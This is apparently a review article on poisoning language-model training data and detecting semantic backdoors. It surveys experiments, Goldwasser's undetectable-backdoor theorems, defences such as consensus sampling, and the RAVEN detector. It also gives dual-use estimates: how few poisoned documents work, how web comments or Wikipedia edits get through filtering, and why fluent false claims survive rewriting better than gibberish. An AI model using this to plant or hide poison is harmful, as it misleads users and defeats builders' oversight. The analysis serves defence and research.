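Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the training data

Largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training data

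If the attack had required a constant 0.0035% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken 9.1 million tokens, or about 5,400 documents. At Zhang and colleagues' main rate of 0.1%, it would have taken about 155,000 documents.

The two studies agree more closely than these figures suggest, since both place the threshold for the gibberish backdoor somewhere between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.001% of the training data was one million tokens, and the backdoor was not clearly effective at a tenth of that amount. Souly and colleagues' version failed at about 168,000 tokens and worked at 420,000.

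A simplified calculation suggests when a fixed count should be enough. Suppose that the training text answers a question falsely F times and truthfully T times. If the model gives the false answer probability q and the true answer 1 − q, its training error on those passages is

−F ln q − T ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when

q = F / (F + T)

Clean text almost never contains a made-up trigger string, so T is close to zero and q is close to 1 however large the dataset is. The model still needs enough examples to learn the behaviour, which would explain why 100 documents were not enough.

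For a familiar fact, T grows with the dataset. With 250 false statements and 1,000 true ones, q is 20%. If the dataset were 20 times as large, with 20,000 true statements, the same 250 false ones would make q only 1.2%, and the poisoner would need 5,000 to get back to 20%. The percentage is then a better guide than the number of false statements. Real models also learn from related text and don't reach this minimum exactly, but the idea fits Yan and colleagues' finding that adding fair examples about Joe Biden weakened the slant against him.

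On this reasoning, an invented safety award for a boiler is closer to a token trigger than to a familiar fact, because other writers won't have heard of the award and so won't have denied it. A slant against heat pumps, however, would compete with everything else people write about them. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't test this difference, because none of their clean data contradicted the planted behaviour.

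### Contradicting what a model already knows

Model builders sometimes update a model by continuing its pre-training on newer text, which gives contributors another opportunity to poison the training data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on statements about 52 well-established facts. They varied the number of false statements, such as one naming Marseille as the capital of France.

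When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers changed little, so false answers mostly replaced true ones. The simplified calculation would predict 50% at an even split. The true statements the models saw in their original pre-training may explain some of the shortfall.

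These percentages are not comparable with the 0.001% figure, because Churina and colleagues' training text consisted only of statements about the tested facts. Their 50% means half of the text about a fact that the model was trained on during the update. An outsider would rarely control that much of the text about a capital city, but could easily write all the text about an obscure product.

How often a statement appears in training does not explain all of the study's results. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, although pre-training text should have reinforced them more often. The shifts were also abrupt, with a visible change after only about 100,000 tokens when every statement was false.

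*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examined whether such a falsehood affects anything beyond the direct answer. The researchers further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on text containing 1,000 false statements about each targeted capital. For comparison, they trained matching models on the same text with the true capitals. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

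The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching models' answers did. The rule can correct a single wrong answer, which hides some of the effect. But even on the individual questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model's answers favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time.

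The falsehood also caused other mistakes. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, although the model chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the rule can select a third city. Checking only for the planted answer would therefore miss much of the damage. These results also suggest that repeating a bare statement implants a belief less deeply than the varied documents Slocum and colleagues used, though the two studies used different tests.

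Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on a small text that included 100 passages based on the posts (1.76% of the text), and repeated the training three times. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the resulting models said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three answers after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to questions that did not mention arson.

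The models often repeated the story without the number, so a check for "183" would have missed those answers. The outcome was also hard to predict. Models from the three training runs made the claim in five, two and eight of 12 answers, and a real contributor would get only one run.

### Medical misinformation

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset and trained models on it, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the dataset was the Pile, and the false information covered 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles.

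The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields, then lowered the amount. When they poisoned only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot gives neither the size of the models nor the error rate of a clean one, so it is unclear how much of the 7% the poison caused. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, calls the increase in risk significant.

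The team estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to write. At about 500 tokens each, those articles would make up 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. The team did not carry out this attack, and the estimate assumes that the same share of poison would work on a much larger dataset. It also leaves out the work of getting the articles into the training data.

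The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, and instruction tuning did not repair them. NYU Langone reports that checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This check can work without knowing how the model was poisoned, but it needs a trusted record of the subject, which medicine has and most consumer products lack.

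### Poisoning through user ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental support to Banerjee and Aarne's concern about companies that train on users' feedback. It showed that one user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could make a model more likely to state a falsehood that user had chosen, even when nobody repeats the request that first produced it.

Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, using 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They tried to make the model accept invented entities, such as a jungle animal called a wag. The share of questions on which it preferred the invented claim rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the form of the request. The share was 97% when the researchers could write the answers themselves, so having to work through the model's own answers weakened the attack but did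 not prevent it.

They also planted fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. After training on 1,000 malicious ratings and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model preferred the false story 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it did so 73% of the time. Scores on a short general knowledge test hardly changed.

The test was easy for the attacker, because an attack counted as a success whenever the model gave the false statement in a pair a higher probability than the other. A model trained without malicious ratings already preferred the fake news about a third of the time. The ordinary ratings concerned unrelated conversations and came from data that Zephyr had already trained on, so they could do little to correct the false claims. Even in the most diluted of these cases, about one rating in 11 was malicious, a share that a single user of a large service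 would struggle to reach. A company could also search the conversations it trains on for highly rated answers that repeat the same odd claim.

### Whether larger models are more susceptible

The clearest evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. In one set, the harmful examples were hostile answers about Joe Biden. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. The evidence that larger models learn faster was only suggestive for a backdoor triggered by the year.

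Results from pre-training experiments are less consistent. Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed about the same number of poisoned documents as smaller ones, despite training on far more clean text. One explanation they offer is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text and found that only the prompt-repeating backdoor clearly worked better in larger models. They caution that they used only about 5% of the full dataset.

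Instruction tuning on clean data may remove more of an implanted bias from larger models than from small ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poison made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. After pre-training, the bias was about as strong in large models as in small ones. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the model with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

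A model's size may also affect how far a falsehood spreads within it. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the three Qwen2.5 models nearly always preferred the false capital when asked directly. But false choices in the game rose by 14.4 points in the model with 0.5 billion weights and by only 3.1 points in the one with 3 billion.

These experiments differ in whether they measure how fast a model learns the poison, how much it retains or how widely it applies what it learned. A larger model could be more susceptible in one respect and less in another. The pre-training experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to leading commercial models, which also go through much more extensive training after pre-training.

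### Getting the text into the training data

Anthropic considers access to the training data a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. It points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

One well-studied way to poison training data is to edit Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that model builders download. Since Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the open dataset they used, they conclude that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that dataset. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset. Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.004% of those documents, although shares of documents and of tokens are not strictly comparable.

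Graf and colleagues estimated how likely poisoning is to succeed through another route, comments on public web pages. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the processing steps used for Dolma 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
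| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the shares gives about 0.13%, so roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed. To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

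This estimate probably understates the difficulty, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but many sites require a login or remove spam. The comparison with 250 documents is also inexact, because the test comments averaged 37.5 words while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues showed that the route exists, but not that 250 short comments would change a model. Operators of propaganda sites aimed at chatbots have an easier first step because they control their own pages, but those pages still have to pass the filters.

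Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference in this test because the filter compared whole documents, and two different news articles with the same comment under them don't match. A filter that looked for repeated passages might catch more of the repeated comments.

Some builders also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. Random tokens have no meaning to preserve in a rewrite, whereas a fluent sentence about an aircraft maker resembles ordinary content. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect belief manipulation to pass most filters, because the text is ordinary English. Gibberish attacks, which need the fewest documents in the laboratory, are therefore among the easiest to filter out. Plausible false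 claims are more likely to reach the model, but changing what it says may take much more text.

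## What theory says about finding hidden behaviour

Probability theory shows how many questions a defender would have to ask a model to find poison in it. Cryptography and learning theory address whether any search could succeed and whether the defender needs to search at all.

### How many questions a random search needs

Suppose that a fraction p of all possible test questions meets the trigger. If a tester picks n questions independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

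(1 − p)ⁿ

If one question in 100,000 concerns heat pumps, a tester who asks 10,000 random questions will miss the topic about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs about 300,000 questions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule. If each random question has probability p of hitting the trigger, a tester who accepts a probability η of missing it needs at least ln(1/η)/p questions, or about 3/p for a 5% risk.

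A popular chatbot answers far more questions than any tester asks. The table assumes 10 million user questions a day and a backdoor that always works when the topic comes up.

| Share of questions that meet the trigger | Poisoned answers per day | Chance that 10,000 test questions all miss | Questions for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 99% | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 300,000 |
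| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 3,000 |

A hit helps only if the tester recognises the answer as wrong. If the behaviour appears in 85% of triggered answers and a reviewer spots one bad answer in ten, the useful hit rate is 0.085p. The tester then needs about 3.5 million questions instead of 300,000.

Detecting a slant takes many answers on the topic, not just one. Suppose that poisoning raises the share of discouraging answers about heat pumps from 20% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 80 answers on the topic from the suspect model and 80 from a clean reference model. A tester who asked questions at random would need about eight million to get 80 about heat pumps.

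### Reach against concealment

A poisoner can hide a backdoor from random testing by choosing a rarer topic, but fewer users will then meet it. If a fraction p of questions trigger the backdoor and users ask N questions a day, the model gives about pN poisoned answers a day, and a tester who asks n random questions can expect about pn hits. The ratio of expected hits to daily poisoned answers is n/N, whatever the value of p. With 10 million user questions a day and 10,000 test questions, the tester can expect one hit for every 1,000 poisoned answers users receive a day.

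Users keep testing the model after its release. If it gives 100 poisoned answers a day, and one in 1,000 people who receive one checks it and complains, the company will get about one complaint every ten days. It may well dismiss the first few as hallucinations.

A tester who suspects the right subject needs far fewer questions. If one question in 20 about home heating concerns heat pumps, restricting the test to home heating raises p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, and 59 questions give a 95% chance of a hit. A tester with no subject in mind could use a program to ask 20 questions on each of 10,000 topics, or 200,000 in total. But a list of that kind would probably miss an invented safety award for one make of boiler.

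This trade-off assumes that testers and users ask about the trigger equally often. Srivastava examines what happens when they don't, with the example of a self-driving car that engineers test mostly on dry roads and then sell to someone who drives only in snow. Let ε be the trigger's share of test questions and δ its share of questions in actual use. A safe model and a poisoned one give identical answers until a question meets the trigger. If none of the m test questions does, the tester has to give both models the same estimate of risk, which must be wrong for at least one of them. In the worst case, the average error is at least

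(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is how much worse the triggered answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the trigger appears in 2% of the questions that heating engineers ask but in 1 in 100,000 test questions. With L = 1 and 10,000 test questions, the average error is at least 0.45 percentage points, when the true risk to those engineers is either zero or 2%.

Srivastava also proves a limit for testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. In the proof, the triggered inputs are scattered at random, so finding one gives no clue to where the others are. Inputs about one topic are related, so a tester who gets one odd answer about heat pumps can ask more questions about them. Random scattering also wouldn't help the poisoner reach users, because Srivastava shows that such triggers turn up, on average, no more often in use than in testing, unless someone with secret information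 supplies them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for one kind of backdoor, no testing method can improve on these figures for random questions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

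A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has two main versions, depending on whether the tester can only give the model inputs or can also read its weights.

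The theorem for testers who can only query the model assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. If it holds, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure for classifiers. The backdoor responds to something like a digital signature, which the model can check but only someone with the key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and seeing existing triggered inputs doesn't help in making new ones.

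Reading the weights may still reveal that the model contains machinery for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for testers who have the weights and the training data, but only for two kinds of simple network. In both, the trainer draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random and then trains only the output layer. The malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof for the other kind assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data, is hard.

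They also considered whether further training would remove a backdoor. They proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under standard training. In practice, anyone who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it learned nothing.

### Why the theorem does not cover topics

The query theorem depends on two properties, and a semantic backdoor that ordinary users trigger has neither. The first is rarity. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggered inputs must have "vanishing density" among normal inputs, because otherwise the backdoored model would behave measurably differently from an honest one. Questions about heat pumps make up a small but fixed share of what people ask. If that share is one in 100,000, a tester who picks questions at random needs 100,000 attempts on average to find one, which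 is laborious but clearly feasible.

The other property is secrecy. Forging a signature requires the key, whereas anyone, including a tester, can ask about heat pumps. The poisoner can't prevent that without also losing the users the backdoor is meant to influence.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of backdoor in a model that screens tax returns. In one, the company that built the model sells tax evaders a secret way of writing their address that makes the model pass their returns. In the other, the model flags everyone on a secret blacklist. People on the blacklist set off the backdoor just by filing a return, as users of a language model can set off a semantic backdoor just by asking about a topic. An auditor who suspected that the model was biased against a particular person could test this by submitting that person's return.

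The query theorem still means that no number of questions can certify that an arbitrary model contains no backdoor of any kind, because it might contain one that needs a key. This limit matters when a poisoner wants to control a model on a few chosen occasions. But the theorem doesn't show that a model could discourage thousands of people from buying heat pumps without anyone being able to find out.

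The theorem about visible weights covers networks that are even less like today's language models, which have dozens of layers and adjust nearly all of their weights in training. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the simple networks have weights from a known random distribution, so a tester knows exactly what a network without a backdoor should look like. Nobody has a comparable description for a trained language model.

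### Attempts to extend the theorem

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result for visible weights to other neural networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this technique impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the 2024 work requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated programs, which real models don't.

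Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. Even a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power could detect it only slightly better than by guessing. The proof requires the first layer to compress the input with fixed random weights. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a set range.

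The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one by brute force wouldn't show that anyone had planted it. The backdoor could defeat a system that has to tell two images apart, but it gives the trainer no way to make a chatbot state a false fact.

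They also show that in one of the 2022 constructions for visible weights, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more strongly than the key does. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any power that outsiders lack.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern networks and reports that defences that examine the weights failed in its experiments. It does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable when the weights are visible. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which is still an open problem. For language models in ordinary use, therefore, nobody has proved that inspection will find a backdoor or built a practical one that provably escapes it.

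### Relearning the trigger from examples

How a backdoor enters the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned training examples alone can't give a poisoner the kind of advantage that a secret key gives a cryptographer. If training on examples teaches a model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. The poisoner can't prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it from the poisoned examples either.

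Kaneko tested this on four models with seven to nine billion weights. The triggers were sequences of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule. Under the easy rule, the number in one secret position had to fall in the upper half of its range. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models told new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the poisoned models still correctly classified 82% to 87% of their training examples.

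The results also matched closely for triggers closer to ordinary language. When the trigger was a writing style, the poisoned models averaged 79% and the defender's models 80%. When it was a type of sentence structure, the figures were 86% and 84%.

A topic is easy to teach a model, so by this argument it is also easy to relearn. But the defender first needs labelled examples, which Kaneko names as the remaining barrier. Min and colleagues used 100 questions about a public figure to plant their backdoor. If one question in 100,000 concerned that person, a defender who didn't know whom to ask about would need some 10 million random questions to collect 100 relevant ones. Relearning is therefore most useful once someone has found several suspicious answers and wants to know exactly what triggers them.

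The proof also assumes that a program can detect from each output whether the backdoor fired and label it accordingly. That was simple in the experiments, where every trigger produced the same phrase. If the backdoor produced a political slant instead, many labels would be wrong. According to a standard result that Kaneko cites, a general learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples when a fraction η of the labels is wrong, or nearly three times as many if η is 20%. The proof does not cover a poisoner who changes the weights directly, as in model editing.

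### Checking each question as it arrives

A defender could also leave the model as it is and try to flag each triggered question when a user asks it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
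3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must belong to a class known in advance. The important property of this class is its VC dimension, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the class of rules "yes if x is above some threshold" has a VC dimension of 1. These rules can give either answer for a single number, but for two numbers, no rule gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger.

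With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times ε times the VC dimension, and never less than one half, where ε is the share of inputs the backdoor affects. Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To achieve this, the defender repeatedly takes a small sample of the suspect function's answers and uses each sample to predict the answer to the input in question. Most of these samples miss the altered inputs, so the majority prediction shows what a normal function would have answered. If the suspect function's answer differs, the defender flags the input.

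The results differ under realistic limits on computing. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence then exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input leads to an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all programs of moderate size, expressed as logic circuits.

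These guarantees don't extend to a slant on heat pumps. They require the trigger to be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, and a poisoner chooses a topic deliberately. A network with billions of weights can also have a VC dimension in the billions. The theorem would then guarantee reliable defence only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and a topic that comes up once in 100,000 questions is thousands of times too common. Random questioning finds common backdoors and this defence covers extremely rare ones, but neither gives a guarantee for the wide range in between.

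### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, where results wrap around as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, say 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The answers are 67 and 83, which add up to 150, or 50 modulo 100. Corrupting the program's answer to 20 + 30 would achieve nothing, because the program never receives that sum. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

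Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to some machine-learning tasks. They assume nothing about the suspect model that a user can't check, but the correct answers must have a suitable structure, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. There is no known rule for working out the right answer about a heat pump's running costs from answers to random questions about other things. Rewording the question instead wouldn't help, since every paraphrase is still about heat pumps. The 2022 paper's own remedy of averaging a model's outputs over small random changes to the input has the same limitation. It works only if the changes are larger than the one that activates the backdoor, and almost any change that keeps the question the same also keeps its topic.

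*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a different approach that does apply to text. It uses several models, some of which must be safe, though nobody has to know which. In each round, a randomly chosen model proposes an answer, and the program calculates the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. Suppose one of three models is poisoned and s is 2. If the poisoned model gives a false answer a probability of 0.30 and the others give it 0.01, the program accepts that answer only about 9% of the times a model proposes it. If the program has accepted nothing after R rounds, it declines to answer.

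For any set of harmful answers, the chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. A poisoner would therefore have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the method allows to be unsafe. This guarantee is strong against an invented award. If the award would appear in one in a million answers from safe models, ten rounds raise the limit only to one in 100,000. But the guarantee is weak against a slant, because safe models' answers sometimes criticise heat pumps too. If 4% of them do, the limit after ten rounds is 40%.

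Fewer rounds tighten the limit but make the program decline to answer more often. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree very little on how probable an answer is. If the shared probability is only 1%, ten rounds end without an answer about 90% of the time. The method also offers no protection if all the supposedly safe models have learned the same falsehood, which could happen if a data contributor's text entered every builder's training data.

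## Trials of detection by questioning the model

Most people who use a chatbot, and many who evaluate one, can only ask it questions and read its answers, without access to its weights, activations or training data. Random questions rarely reach a narrow topic, so these testers have to choose their questions well, and they need a standard for judging the answers.

### What benchmarks sample

A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards that use 14,042 and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from versions of MMLU.

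If an altered fact makes a model get one of the 14,042 questions wrong, its score falls by 0.007 percentage points. For a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 14,042) ≈ 0.34 percentage points

Replacing the questions with similar ones would therefore typically change the score nearly 50 times as much as the altered fact does. A tester with a clean reference model could notice the altered fact by comparing the two models' answers to each question, but only if the benchmark includes a question about that fact, which the one in the PoisonGPT test did not.

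Multiple-choice tests are even less suited to finding a slant. A model can answer every multiple-choice question about heating physics correctly and still steer everyone who asks for advice away from heat pumps.

### Checking answers against reference works

Testers can also ask their own questions and check the answers against an encyclopedia or a specialist database. This worked well for the medical misinformation described earlier, but few reference works cover obscure facts such as a boiler manufacturer's awards.

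If an encyclopedia doesn't mention the invented safety award, the tester still doesn't know whether the claim is true, and treating every unlisted claim as false would mean rejecting many true statements about small companies. A poisoner may also have put the falsehood into the reference work itself, for example by editing Wikipedia to influence training data, which would mislead any tester who consulted the edited page.

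No reference work gives a single correct answer to a contested question such as whether a household should buy a heat pump, because the answer depends on the building, the climate and energy prices. Every sentence of a slanted answer can also pass a fact check if the answer describes real drawbacks at length and leaves out the benefits.

### Comparing models with each other

When a tester can't check an answer in a reference work, they can put the same question to several models and look for the one that disagrees. This method relies on unpoisoned models making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures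 were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

Every model a tester consults may make the same error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on one question they all chose the same wrong answer. Comparing the models' answers would not expose such an error, or a planted falsehood that every model had learned.

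The tester may not know which models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of poisoning, because the model that disagrees may be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compared the answers of 15 models to legal questions. A majority vote was correct on 84.3% of them, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was correct on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong but at least one model was right. On those questions, a detector that treated minority answers as suspect would have flagged correct ones.

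Comparing answers across models works best when the poisoned model gets wrong a fact that other models reliably get right, such as the capital of France. It works less well for the boiler award, because the other models have no information about it and might also produce made-up details.

### How RAVEN works

Min and colleagues designed RAVEN to find semantic backdoors by combining a comparison between models with a check on how much each model's own answers vary. The idea is that a backdoored model will give the same answer every time, and that other models will disagree with it. The procedure has seven steps:

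1. Choose 12 sensitive topics and pair each with three viewpoints or aspects, giving 36 pairs. For vaccination, these are advocacy, scepticism and uncertainty.
2. Write ten open-ended questions for each pair, or 360 in total.
3. Ask each of five models every question six times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
4. Group each model's six answers to a question by meaning. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers match if each implies the other.
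5. Calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the six answers spread across the groups.
6. If the entropy is at most 0.3, take an answer from the model's largest group and compare it with the other models' main answers.
7. Combine the model's consistency and its disagreement with the others into a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

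SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Six answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If five agree and one differs, the entropy is

−(5/6 × ln 5/6 + 1/6 × ln 1/6) ≈ 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45

The lowest entropy above zero that six answers can produce exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so by the printed formula RAVEN can flag a model only when all six answers fall into one group. Min and colleagues don't specify the type of logarithm, but they give an entropy of 1.33 for an example with four groups, which matches natural logarithms and a split of two, two, one and one. They also report an entropy of 0.1 for a flagged answer about Tesla, which six answers cannot produce, so the program may not have followed the formula exactly.

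Requiring unanimity makes RAVEN likely to miss backdoors that don't work every time. If a backdoor produces the same message in 85% of answers, all six answers will contain it for only about 38% of questions (0.85⁶). An unpoisoned model that gives its usual view 95% of the time will give unanimous answers to about 74% of questions. The grouping rule may also hide a slant. If two long answers discourage the user from buying a heat pump, one because of noise and the other because of cost, they would count as different because neither implies the other.

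The suspicion score is

S = 0.5 × confidence + 0.5 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the model's answers are unanimous, and divergence is the percentage of other models whose main answer differs. If the answers are unanimous and three of the other four models disagree, the score should be 87.5. In Min and colleagues' results, however, such cases score between 85.0 and 92.5. Their table also lists how strongly the answers contradict each other. The scores tend to rise with this measure, so the program probably used it even though the formula doesn't include it.

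### "Semantic backdoors" in public models

Min and colleagues applied RAVEN to GPT-4o and four open-weight models that they had not altered. They report semantic backdoors in 9 of the 12 topics, all except Amazon, McDonald's and artificial intelligence. For example, Mistral-7B consistently answered that no valid philosophical arguments supported uncertainty about vaccines, and GPT-4o answered that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings.

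The count of nine topics sounds more alarming than the data justify. RAVEN asked five models 30 questions on each topic, which gave it 150 chances to find something. If unpoisoned models produced a unanimous but unusual answer in just 1% of these cases, independently of each other, the chance of at least one such answer on a topic would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

About nine in 12 topics would then contain a "backdoor" by chance. The real rate for unpoisoned models is unknown, because Min and colleagues had no independent evidence of which public models were clean. They list the 12 combinations of model and question, out of 1,800, that scored at least 85.

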